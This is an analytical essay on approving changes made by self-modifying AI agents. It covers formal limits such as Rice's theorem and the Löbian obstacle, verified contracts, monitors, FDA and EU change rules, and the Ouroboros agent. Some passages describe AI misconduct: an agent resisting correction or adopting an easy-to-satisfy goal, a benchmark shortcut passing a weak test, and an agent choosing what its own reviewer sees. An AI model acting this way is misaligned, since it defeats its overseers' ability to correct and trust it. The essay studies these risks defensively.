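Any gate will therefore misjudge some skill. For example, a skill could contain a copy of the gate and run it on the skill's own text, then pay double if the copy accepts and the correct amount if it rejects. The gate would then either accept a skill that overpays or reject one that never overpays.

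*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses self-referring programs to derive a similar limit on gates that compare a proposed change with the current agent. It concludes that a better measure of quality cannot remove this limit, but that restrictions such as bounded evaluation and a finite set of proposals can.

The argument is sound, but a shop can accept its conclusion. If the gate rejects the skill in the example, the shop loses a harmless routine but no money. A gate can still guarantee that everything it accepts is safe, as long as it rejects whatever it cannot verify. A gate that rejects everything also meets this standard, so the shop would have to monitor how many useful skills get through.

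The shop also controls the third premise. Instead of writing programs, the assistant could fill in a table that lists carriers, permitted delays and one of three fixed refund amounts. A short program can check such a table completely. Schmidhuber similarly replies to Rice's theorem that it covers infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. But a limited number of possibilities can still be far too many to check one by one, as with all possible emails of a thousand characters.

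The theorem also does not prevent proofs about particular programs. Programmers and verification tools regularly produce such proofs, and a gate can accept any skill that comes with one.

### When a system has to trust its successor

The shop's gate stays the same while the skills change. The problem is harder when a change replaces the part of the system that does the proving. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

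Suppose assistant A acts only after proving that an action is safe, and wants to hand over to B, a faster version that follows the same rule. A cannot check all of B's future actions in advance, because working them out is the job it wants B to do. It needs a general argument:

1. B acts only after proving that an action is safe.
2. Whatever B proves to be safe really is safe.
3. Therefore B's actions are safe.

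A can establish the first step by examining B's code. The second step is the problem because B uses the same rules of proof as A, so A would have to prove that its own proofs can be trusted.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows what happens if it tries. Let $T$ be the system of proof that A and B share, let $\varphi$ be any statement, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ can prove $\varphi$". The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". The theorem states:

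$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

So, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, $T$ can prove "if $T$ can prove this statement, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. If A could establish the second step for every statement, it could also prove every statement, including "a refund of a million dollars is safe", and its proofs would be worthless. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. Under that theorem, ordinary arithmetic can prove that it never leads to a contradiction only if it does lead to one.

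This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle. A can still approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove that certain weaker ones are trustworthy. These systems can be arranged in a ladder, where each adds to the one below it the assumption that the lower one is trustworthy. An assistant on rung 100 can approve a successor on rung 99, which can approve one on rung 98. After a hundred replacements no rungs are left, and each version could prove less than the one before.

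The obstacle appears to affect Schmidhuber's machine too. He answers the worry that a later rewrite could do damage by noting that the machine makes its first rewrite only if that rewrite is provably good for all the rewrites that follow. If the new version will also act on proofs, such a general argument seems to need the second step above.

The shop can avoid the obstacle by keeping the gate outside the assistant and not letting the assistant replace it. The gate then checks each new version of the assistant and never has to check itself. The drawback is that people have to vouch for the gate, and the assistant cannot improve it.

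### Proposed ways round the obstacle

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) propose replacing certainty with probability, starting from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their first theorem is about an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation, and it assumes that a plan's value depends only on outward behaviour. For any plan that involves self-modification, there is then an equally good plan with the same behaviour and no modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because no version of the agent has to trust a later one.

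Their second theorem lets the agent decide one situation at a time, which is more realistic, but it has to rule out coordination failures. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now, and it would gain from a modification that forced it to press green both times.

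Assuming that such traps never occur comes close to assuming that the agent already makes good decisions. Demski and colleagues call this "bold and unjustifiable" and try narrower assumptions. They describe their results as sketches and say that theorems of this type are far from offering significant practical advice. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent be slightly wrong about its own future choices. This error carries over in full to the final result, so the guarantee returns only if learning reduces the error to zero.

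Other proposals change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief are subject to the obstacle, and constructs two that avoid it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) suggests changing the condition under which an agent may act. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers estimates that later arguments can overturn, and finds it plausible that a system of such estimates could trust itself.

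All of this is theory so far. Even a complete solution would show only that a trustworthy system can approve a similar successor. Somebody would still have to establish that the first version was trustworthy.

### Whether a system would keep its goals

A successor could reason perfectly and still pursue a different goal. A rational agent would arguably prevent this. If the refund assistant values correct refunds, it should expect fewer of them from a successor that values short conversations, so it has a reason to reject it. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proves a version of this claim for an agent that judges modifications by its present utility function and makes them only for a strict gain.

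Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined when the argument fails. Every action in their model has an effect on the world and also selects the agent's next policy or next utility function. The outcome depends on how the agent values the future:

- An agent may value the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. It then has a reason to adopt one that is easy to satisfy, for example by counting every closed conversation as a success.
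- An agent may use its present utility function but overlook how a modification will change its later actions. It may then alter its goals by accident.
- An agent that uses its present utility function and foresees the effects of modifications has no reason to abandon its goals.

An agent has an incentive to adopt an easier goal only if it can change its utility function, not just its policy.

Preserving a system's goal is useful only if the goal is good. An assistant that aimed for high ratings would have the same reason to keep its aim as one with a better goal, and so to resist an employee who tried to correct it. Demski and colleagues treat this as a further problem for research on trust between agents, because an AI system should not want to interfere when a person tries to modify it.

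These theorems also describe agents that calculate expected utility. The refund assistant has no written utility function, and the weaker refusals that Shao and colleagues measured came from accumulated experience, not from an agent's decision to change its goals. A theorem about such decisions does not rule out that drift.

### Proofs that come with the code

A much more modest aim is to prove that one piece of code obeys one safety rule. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed a method for this, called proof-carrying code, for computer owners who have to run programs from people they have no reason to trust. The owner publishes a rule, such as "never write outside this part of memory". The program's author sends the program with a proof that it follows the rule. A small checker on the owner's computer verifies the proof and rejects the program if any step fails or the proof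 does not match the program.

Finding a proof can take great effort, but checking one is routine. The owner has to trust the checker, the rule and the description of the machine, but not the author or the tool that found the proof. This suits a self-modifying assistant, because the assistant has to find the proof and the checker can be small enough for people to analyse completely, as Anderson required. If the assistant later edits the skill, the checker has to examine the new version. A harmless skill is still rejected if it has no proof, a limitation that follows from Rice's theorem.

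The method works less well for a skill that calls a language model, because nobody can derive the model's answers from its weights.

### Contracts around an unreliable model

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by enclosing each call to the model in a wrapper with a contract, so it doesn't need to prove anything about the model itself. The contract specifies what must be true of the input and what must then be true of the output.

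1. The wrapper sends the model a prompt and receives an answer.
2. A checker compares the answer with the contract. If the answer passes, the program uses it.
3. If the answer fails, the wrapper tells the model which conditions it broke and asks again. The experiments allowed five attempts.
4. If every attempt fails, the wrapper runs a fallback, a simple program that contains no model and that a verifier has already proved to satisfy the contract.

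Every output has therefore either passed the check or come from the fallback. Let $\Phi$ be the condition on the input $x$, let $\Psi$ be the condition on the output, and let $f_\theta$ be the wrapped call to a model with weights $\theta$. Then

$$\text{for all } \theta \text{ and } x: \quad \Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(x, f_\theta(x))$$

This holds for all weights, so retraining the model cannot break it. In Irregular's experiment, a contract on one of the services sharing the model would have survived the retraining, but it would have prevented the loss of the refusal only if it covered that case.

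SEVerA also lets the agent evolve. A planning model writes new agent programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier rejects any program it cannot prove meets the overall specification, and the planning model uses the error reports to try again.

One test resembles the refund assistant's work. It used simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, a benchmark with rules on matters such as refunds and booking changes. Every agent in the table used the same small model, Qwen3-8B.

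| Agent | Retail requests resolved | Retail violations | Airline requests resolved | Airline violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 11.3% | 76.3% | 13.2% | 68.4% |
| Self-evolving agent without contracts | 49.4% | 10.3% | 44.7% | 25.5% |
| Agent-C, a hand-built agent with a rule checker | 42.2% | 0% | 39.4% | 0% |
| SEVerA | 53.6% | 0% | 52.6% | 0% |

The contracts removed the violations without making the agent less useful, but it is less certain that they made it more useful. Only 38 airline conversations remain after excluding the training cases and the planner's examples, so the lead of 52.6% over 44.7% amounts to three conversations. The zero violation counts are more certain because they follow from the design, but they cover only the rules in the checker.

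Nearly half the requests still failed. The fallback supplied the final output in 15.6% of retail cases and 21.6% of airline cases. This kind of fallback keeps the agent within the rules but seldom helps the customer, and an agent that used only the fallback resolved about 5% of requests.

The guarantee also holds only if the checkers, the stated properties of the library functions, and the tool that translates Dafny into Python are correct, which Banerjee and colleagues assume. It does not limit how many times the agent calls the model or how much those calls cost.

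### Handing over to a simpler controller

Control engineers use a related arrangement, the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complicated controller runs the machine while a monitor watches it. If the machine nears a state from which a simple, well-understood controller could no longer recover it, the monitor hands control to the simple one. The safety argument depends on the monitor and the simple controller, so engineers can keep changing the complicated one.

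The monitor has to hand control to the simple controller while recovery is still possible. Because a refund is hard to get back, the shop's monitor would have to intervene at the request stage, before any money moves. The simple controller could be the version of the assistant that the manager approved in March, which drafts refunds for an employee to pay. Customers would wait longer for refunds, but this version cannot pay anyone itself.

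Banerjee and colleagues argue that runtime monitors are limited to the behaviour they observe and cannot guarantee safety on unseen inputs. This is a fair criticism of monitors that look for familiar signs of trouble, but a monitor that checks every payment beforehand can enforce its rule on any input. Zhang and Zhang's non-amplification theorem relies on the same fact. Agent-C had no violations in the table above either. A proof in advance adds the assurance that the program has something acceptable to do when a check fails.

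### One contract for the refund assistant

Suppose the shop wants to guarantee that it never refunds more than a customer paid. For a given order, let $P$ be the amount paid, $R$ the amount already refunded and $x$ the next refund. The contract is

$$x \geq 0 \quad \text{and} \quad R + x \leq P$$

Comparing $x$ with $P$ alone would not be enough, because two $40 refunds on a $60 order would each pass and the customer would receive $80.

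If the model's answer keeps breaking the contract, the fallback pays nothing and passes the case to an employee. The total refunded, $R$, therefore never exceeds $P$, however many refunds the assistant makes and whatever happens to its notes, skills or model. This is because $R$ starts at zero, any refund that passes the check leaves it at or below $P$, and the fallback leaves it unchanged.

A different fallback could reduce the request to the largest permitted amount, $P - R$. This also satisfies the contract, but if the model misread a message and requested $4,000, the customer would receive the full $60. The proof doesn't establish which fallback is better, so somebody at the shop has to choose.

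The guarantee holds only if every refund passes through the check and the figures for $P$ and $R$ are correct. The system must also check the refund and update the total in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the assistant could both read $R = 0$ and each refund $40. The contract does not cover store credit unless the shop counts it as a refund.

The contract also permits much that the shop would not want. The assistant could refund every order in full, whether or not the customer had asked, so the shop still needs the daily limit. The contract does not require the assistant to pay refunds that the shop owes, so an assistant that refused every customer a refund would still comply.

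The shop could add a second contract that allows postage refunds only for parcels more than five days late. A verifier could then prove that a skill follows this rule, but only after someone defines "late" for a parcel with no delivery date. If the definition counts an empty date as late, the proof will be valid, but the assistant will still issue the same wrong refunds as before.

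## Where the approval step should sit

Tests and proofs can support an approval, but somebody still has to decide on the change. The shop can place that decision at different points. Under a release-only policy, the assistant may propose changes to itself, but they take effect only in an ordinary reviewed release. Under change-by-change approval, a person approves each change before it takes effect in the running assistant. Under an advance range, a person approves a class of changes, along with tests and limits, before any of those changes exists, and the assistant then makes changes of that class by itself.

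### Changes only through a release

A post on the Eka blog describes an agent that works on its own source code under a release-only policy. The agent cannot write to the code it is running. It edits a separate copy on a fresh branch and opens a pull request, which its developer may merge. The agent restarts with the new code after the developer deploys it. Changes made this way include retries for failed network calls, a searchable log of the agent's conversations and a set of file tools. The post is written in the agent's own voice, so it illustrates the design but is not evidence of how well it works.

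At its best, this policy lets the shop test the system as a whole before any customer uses it, and go back to one complete earlier version if needed. It suits changes to credentials, tools, tests and the harness, where a mistake can affect everything the assistant does and a week's delay usually does little harm.

The delay does more harm when something has broken. Say a carrier redesigns its tracking page and the assistant can no longer find the delivery date. If the shop releases new versions every two weeks, a repair waits about a week on average. At 30 queries a day about late parcels, employees would have to answer roughly 210 by hand.

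It is also easy to apply the policy only to code. The Eka post rules out runtime self-modification because new code takes effect only after a restart. But the agent keeps notes in memory across restarts, and the conversation log gave later versions much more old material to draw on. If those notes and logs reach the model again, they can change its behaviour without a pull request. A strict release-only policy would have to freeze memory as well, so the refund assistant would learn nothing about a slow tracking page until the next release.

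### Approval of each live change

The shop could instead put a repaired routine into use on the day the assistant writes it. The assistant would save the routine in a holding area that the live system never reads, and a separate program would test it on stored orders. An engineer would then see the code, the test results, the conversation that prompted the change and a list of what the routine can access. If she approved, the program would copy that exact version into the live library and keep the old version.

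This works best for an urgent, self-contained change whose effects a person can judge from a page or two. The wait falls from a week to perhaps a few hours. In the healthcare software project that Ferris and Bonilla studied, the operator used the same policy for her agents' lessons, and the project stored a lesson only if she agreed.

The main cost is the reviewer's attention. A rough calculation shows when it is worth spending. Let $p$ be the chance that a change is harmful, $q$ the chance that the reviewer would notice, $L$ the loss per day from a harmful change and $D$ the number of days before somebody would otherwise discover it. Let $c$ be the cost of the reviewer's time and $w$ the cost of waiting for her. Review before use pays for itself on average if

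$$p\,q\,L\,D > c + w$$

For a note about a carrier's tracking page, the shop might estimate $p = 1\%$, $q = 50\%$, $L = \$20$ and $D = 7$. Review would save 70 cents on average but take three minutes of an employee's time, which costs about $2. For a new routine that decides which parcels count as late, the estimates might be $p = 10\%$, $q = 50\%$, $L = \$300$ and $D = 7$. Review would save $105 on average and cost perhaps $50, with $20 for half an hour's work and $30 for the delay.

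These figures are invented, and averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. The formula also treats each change separately, although they all share one reviewer's attention. If the shop sends her 200 notes a week, she will probably notice less when she reads the routines, so $q$ falls for the routines, where it matters most.

Approving changes one at a time also leaves their combined effects untested, so the shop needs to test the complete assistant from time to time.

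### Predetermined change control plans

Approving a range of changes in advance applies the idea of Zhang and Zhang's transition envelope, which covers a single grant, to changes in general. US medical device regulation already has a version of this. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again, provided it makes them as the plan prescribes.

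Recommendations for AI devices appear in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is guidance and does not itself bind manufacturers. A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. It also states how often updates will happen, whether every device will receive the same update, and whether software will install it automatically. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
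2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. It fixes the pass mark in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, its effect on the other changes, and the effect of making all of them.

The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps these three parts.

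Several details of the 2024 text would be useful for a self-modifying assistant. The manufacturer keeps test data separate from training data, so the model cannot learn the test. It compares each new version with the original device as well as the latest version, which helps reveal a slow decline. If an update fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, it records the failure and does not install the update. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Without this limit on retesting, a faulty update with a one in twenty chance of passing by luck would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

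Plans may also cover updates that software installs without human involvement. The FDA is willing to consider these but regards them as more complex, and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on what the updates may do.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, but the model's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) must stay within a stated margin of the original device's.

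The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 95% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. The manufacturer then has to show that the new version's true sensitivity is above 93%. If the new version detects 945 of 1,000 test emergencies, the 95% confidence interval starts at about 93.1%, and the update passes. If it detects 189 of 200, the measured sensitivity is again 94.5%, but the smaller sample widens the interval, which now starts at about 91.3%, and the update fails.

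In another version of the example, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that it can now also predict instability before it begins. The plan's measures, false alarm rate and sensitivity, are unchanged. But the manufacturer needs a new authorisation to offer prediction, because it is a new use and the plan contains no methods for testing it. This version is the most relevant to self-modifying systems, because nobody set out to add the new ability.

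A change can also be on the list and still fall outside the authorisation. In the FDA's example of software that recommends ventilator settings, the plan allowed retraining for a certain group of patients, but the manufacturer had to use a different standard for the correct answers than its protocol specified, so that change also needed a new authorisation. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes unlawful to sell, and the FDA may seek to have it seized. Changing the plan itself generally requires another application.

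### The EU's rules on systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, uses a similar idea for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

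Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning after sale does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the time of the original assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that documentation to describe the planned changes in detail and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. A hiring tool could therefore adjust how it ranks applicants within documented limits, but if its provider adapted it to choose employees for dismissal, its intended purpose would have changed.

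The American and European rules differ in who approves the range of permitted changes. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it. Under the AI Act, providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring. The company that wants to change its system therefore also judges whether the range is acceptable, although public authorities can examine its documentation later.

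Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, but it does not require a person to approve each change. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Self-modification makes the system harder to understand, because someone who learned how it behaved in March may misjudge the version running in October. The article does require two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, but they confirm a result, not a change to the system.

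The high-risk requirements, including human oversight, do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements for assessment. Under the full text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI connected with products under the safety laws in Annex I.

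The amendments leave the wording of Articles 3(23), 14 and 43(4) unchanged. The postponement does not mention the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but a conformity assessment measures a system against the postponed requirements, so Article 43 can have little practical effect before those requirements apply.

A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hiring tool sold in early 2027 could therefore stay outside the requirements until its design changed significantly. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a substantial modification. It is unclear how this applies to a system that keeps learning, because an older system has no original assessment in which its provider could have planned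 the changes.

The refund assistant is probably not a high-risk system, since paying shop refunds is not among the listed uses. The shop can use both laws as models.

### Approving updates to a robot

A plan for a medical device can list a few changes, but a household robot may work for years among people and objects its makers never saw. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on human-shaped robots that keep improving after deployment. In its framework, every proposed update has to pass a series of checks before the robot adopts it. Approval therefore applies to each update, whereas for a conventional machine it applies to the finished product.

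The checks run from cheap to expensive. An update must first be small enough for people to detect and reverse it if it proves harmful. It then has to work in a simulation. The next check, called monotonicity, protects a chosen set of safety skills. If $m_k$ measures skill $k$, with higher values being safer, the requirement is

$$m_k(\text{new version}) \geq m_k(\text{old version}) \quad \text{for every protected skill } k$$

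An improvement elsewhere cannot make up for a loss in one of these skills. For example, a new routine might help the refund assistant answer twice as many customers, but the routine would fail if it also made the assistant less likely to refuse a fraudulent request. The final check compares the robot's goals with what its operator wants. People can still pause the whole process, restore an earlier version and lock critical parts, such as a tested walking controller.

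Nguyen and colleagues also identify several gaps that would make it hard to certify updates this way. Existing safety standards assume that a machine's behaviour stays fixed after certification. To their knowledge, no humanoid system explicitly enforces monotonicity. There is also no benchmark designed for humanoids that keep changing, and one day's score gives little information about how a robot will develop. Current safeguards also largely fail to account for changes in the robot's body. A worn joint can make the simulation wrong, so a dangerous update may pass.

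One suggestion is to turn robot safety standards into rules so that a program can check each update against them. ShieldAgent, which inspired this suggestion, checks the actions of software agents and detected 90.1% of violations in tests. At that rate, about one in ten violations would get through, so such a check would still need the other safeguards.

The permitted size of an update can also depend on how reliable the robot's model of itself is. After someone replaces the gripper, that model is unreliable, so only small corrections would pass until the robot had gained experience with the new one. If the shop's provider changed the language model, the shop could likewise send all new routines to an engineer until it had repeated its tests.

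### Four changes to the refund assistant

The shop does not have to choose one policy for everything.

| Change | Suitable policy | Time until use | What the shop can reverse | Reviewers' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A note about a carrier | Advance range | Seconds | The note, and most of its effects | A weekly sample |
| A new parsing routine | Change-by-change approval, then a range for repairs | Hours, then minutes | The routine, but not refunds already paid | One careful review for each new routine |
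| A new payment tool | Release only | Days or weeks | The tool, but not money already paid | A full review and a new grant |
| A higher refund limit | Release only, after the manager's decision | Days | The limit, but not money already paid | A decision by someone responsible for the money |

A note can take effect immediately if its format limits what it can express. The shop could give the assistant a table with columns for the carrier, the kind of delay, its usual length and an expiry date. "This carrier's tracking page runs a day behind" fits the table, but "refund postage when the box arrives dented" does not, so it would go to a person for approval. A rule based on topic, such as allowing any note about deliveries, might let both through.

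An employee could read 20 of the 200 new notes each week. If ten of the 200 were wrong, she would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one. If only two were wrong, the chance would be about one in five. Sampling therefore suits notes that do little harm individually, because it can reveal a common fault but will usually miss a rare one.

The parsing routine reads a carrier's tracking page and extracts the delivery date. An engineer should approve the first version, because it determines how cases such as an empty date are handled. She can also set limits then for later repairs. A repaired routine would have to return either a date or "unknown", have no access to the payment tool, and give the right answer on a set of saved pages that the assistant cannot see. If a repair met these conditions, the assistant could restore the service without further approval when the carrier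 redesigns its page on a Saturday night.

If the assistant also extended the routine to predict when missing parcels would arrive, the change would fall outside the range, much as when the intensive care software began to predict emergencies. The prediction might be useful, but the shop could not use the saved pages to check its accuracy and would have to decide whether to rely on it.

A new payment tool extends what the assistant can do with money. It needs credentials and tests with the rest of the system, and its payments must count towards the daily total. Speed matters less here, because customers can still receive refunds through the old tool. The assistant can write the code and the tests, but they should go into service through an ordinary release.

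The assistant should not be allowed to raise its own refund limit, even within a set range. It may report how many legitimate refunds the current limit has delayed, but a manager should decide whether to raise it, and any increase should be made through a release. A lower limit can take effect immediately because it only reduces the assistant's authority.

### Is an advance range too narrow or too wide?

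A sceptic could argue that no useful range exists. If the shop can describe the permitted changes precisely, a programmer could write most of them in advance, so self-modification would add little. If it describes them loosely, as "changes that improve service", the approval covers almost anything, including changes to the rule about dented boxes.

The FDA's examples give some support to the first half of this objection. The plans in these examples allow a manufacturer to retrain a model for the same task or add compatible cameras or X-ray machines, but new abilities, such as finding a collapsed lung with software built to check feeding tubes, need a new authorisation. A self-modifying agent is attractive largely because it can find solutions that nobody planned, and these are the changes most likely to fall outside a plan.

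However, a range can be precise about a change's effects without describing its content. Nobody could write down the intensive care software's new weights in advance, so the plan specifies the task, the data, the tests and the pass mark. Similarly, the shop cannot know how a carrier will redesign its tracking page, but it can state what a correct reading of the page would be. Both ranges are narrow and still save a good deal of work.

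This answer is convincing only if a test can recognise a good result. The shop cannot set a meaningful pass mark beforehand for a new general instruction or a change in how much the assistant trusts customers, so a person should judge each such change or leave it for a release.

Even within a narrow range, repeated small changes can add up to a large one. The FDA asks for the combined effect of a limited number of planned changes, but an assistant might make hundreds, and nobody can assess all their combinations in advance. The shop could end its approval of the range after 50 changes or 30 days, whichever came first, and test the complete assistant against the version the manager originally approved. She would then decide whether to renew the approval. This may be a better use of her attention than hundreds of separate requests, since people reject plans far more often than permission prompts.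 Her decision also matters more, because an error in the range affects every change made under it.

The shop's records can show whether the range needs adjusting. If most proposals fall outside it and reviewers approve nearly all of them after a careful look, the range is probably too narrow. If employees often have to undo changes that passed the tests, the range is too wide or the tests are too weak. The manager, not the assistant, should adjust the range.

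## Being able to build such a system and having grounds to trust it

Suppose the refund assistant has worked within its approved range of changes for six months. It has kept up with every carrier's new tracking page, customers seldom complain, and the employee who used to read a weekly sample of its notes has stopped. The manager now wants it to handle warranty claims, where one mistake can cost $500. Someone has built the assistant, it seems to work well, and the staff trust it, but the manager still needs to know whether they have good grounds to.

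| Claim | What it means | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can build it | A system that changes itself runs and keeps its changes | One working example |
| It performs well | It does a stated job at a stated rate of success | Measured results on that job |
| People trust it | They rely on it without checking everything it does | How people behave towards it |
| They have grounds to trust it | Evidence about the system as it runs now justifies that much reliance | Tests, proofs, limits and records that still apply |

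A system is trustworthy if it would do what people rely on it to do. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) treats trustworthiness as a property of the system and trust as an attitude users have towards it. Users can trust a system more or less than it deserves. Too much trust leads them to over-rely on it, as *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) explains, and too little leads them to leave a useful system unused.

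*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes testing whether trust is warranted by asking whether people would trust the system less if someone made it less trustworthy. The shop's staff probably wouldn't, because if a new skill made the assistant worse at recognising fraud, the chat window would look the same and nobody would be reading the notes. By this test their trust is unwarranted, even if the assistant has no faults today and never lets them down.

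A system can also be dependable without anyone being able to show that it is. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, separated reaching a required level of dependability from gaining confidence that a system has reached it. They were writing about software for aircraft and trains, and concluded that nobody could demonstrate the very highest levels for complex software. A refund assistant needs much less dependability, but its software may change several times a day.

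The claim that such systems can be built has the most support. In a survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them. Wen does not think existing studies show that improvement reliably accelerates, and counts independent validation among the main constraints.

### Ouroboros and its deployment, Hope

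*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest public example of a system that edits its own core code in daily use, a coding agent also called Ouroboros. The paper's figures run to 6 August 2026. The agent's software consists of a launcher and a repository. The launcher starts the agent, supervises its processes and carries out an emergency stop, and it lies outside the code the agent edits. The repository, which the agent does edit, holds almost everything else, including the prompts, tools, memory handling and logic for reviewing changes. Each accepted edit becomes part of the program that runs the agent's later tasks.

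An edit goes through these steps:

1. The program runs fixed checks on matters such as the version number and the size of the code.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the exact proposed diff.
3. A panel of language models reviews the diff against the agent's "constitution", a written set of principles. If too few reviewers respond, the edit cannot count as having passed.
4. The program calculates the fingerprint again, and abandons the edit if the text has changed during the review.
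5. If the fingerprints match and the panel has not blocked the edit, the program commits it to the repository.

The agent's owner decides which edits the agent may make to the repository. One mode blocks all edits, another allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and a third also allows edits to protected files if they pass review. The owner also chooses whether an additional model reads the whole repository to check how an edit fits with the rest.

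To stop the agent, its operator types /panic in a private channel. The supervisor reads this command before the agent handles the message, and ends every process. The spending limit is also external to the agent, which cannot raise it with its ordinary tools.

Hope is the longest-running publicly documented Ouroboros deployment. It began in February 2026 and has interacted with about 3,600 people through seven channels, including web chat, voice and email. Users can point out faults and suggest features, but Hope decides which changes to pursue.

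| Hope, over 161 days | Figure |
|---|---|
| Self-modification commits | 1,085 |
| Share of commits written by the agent | 94.2% |
| Reviewed attempts to edit itself | 1,522 |
| Share blocked in recent reviews | 63.5% |
| Kinds of recurring error on its register | 40, with 659 recurrences |
| Public messages handled | 222,474 |
| Spending on models | $110,600 |

Some of the edits were plainly useful. When people complained that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, it found the cause and added a check for duplicates. Hope also fixed its long self-reviews, which kept failing because the package of code for the reviewing model was too large. It wrote a new way to assemble the package that favours files many others depend on, but this meant that the agent had written the rule for which of its files a reviewer would see.

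Hope is strong evidence that people can build such a system and keep it running for months. The evidence about its conduct is weaker. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no recorded episode in which Hope resisted shutdown, but they don't say how many times the operator tried to shut it down. They also acknowledge that they followed a single line of versions. The table counts messages and edits but doesn't show how often Hope answered correctly or made good changes.

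### What the benchmark records measured

Ouroboros also holds several benchmark records. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks, it completed 86.97% of 445 attempts. An audit found that one of the successful attempts had used a shortcut to pass a weak test, and counting it as a failure lowered the score to 86.74%. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of ordinary desktop programs, it scored 90.69%.

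All these scores come from frozen copies with self-modification switched off. This is sound practice, because a score is hard to interpret if the system changes during the test. But Hope, the version that keeps changing, developed separately from these copies and has no score.

The records also don't show how much self-modification helped. On Terminal-Bench, the strongest rival ran on a different language model, which may account for some of the difference. When both systems used the same model, Ouroboros did better than Claude Code on CL-Bench, which tests learning over a series of tasks, but was about level with Codex on SWE-bench Pro (58.2% against 59.4%) and with Claude Code on GAIA, a test of research with tools (78.2% against 78.8%). Razzhigaev and colleagues did not compare the agent with its own harness from before it began to edit itself, which would have been the most direct test.

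### From "it works" to "it can be trusted"

The manager's reasoning about warranty claims needs several premises that people seldom state:

1. The assistant has done its work well.
2. The assistant that runs tomorrow will be the same in every way that matters.
3. Tomorrow's work will resemble the work it has done.
4. If it had done harm, somebody would have noticed.
5. A system that does its work well also keeps to its limits.
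6. Therefore the shop has grounds to trust it tomorrow.

The conclusion follows if all five premises hold. The shop can check whether the work has gone well by examining a random sample of finished cases, which is much better evidence than a lack of complaints.

Trust in a system assumes that it stays the same, and self-modification directly undermines that assumption. Even a change that leaves the code alone can do so. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that an agent that switches to another model may become more capable, refuse different things and be easier to manipulate, while looking the same to its users. They therefore treat the choice of model as a configuration change that someone must be able to audit.

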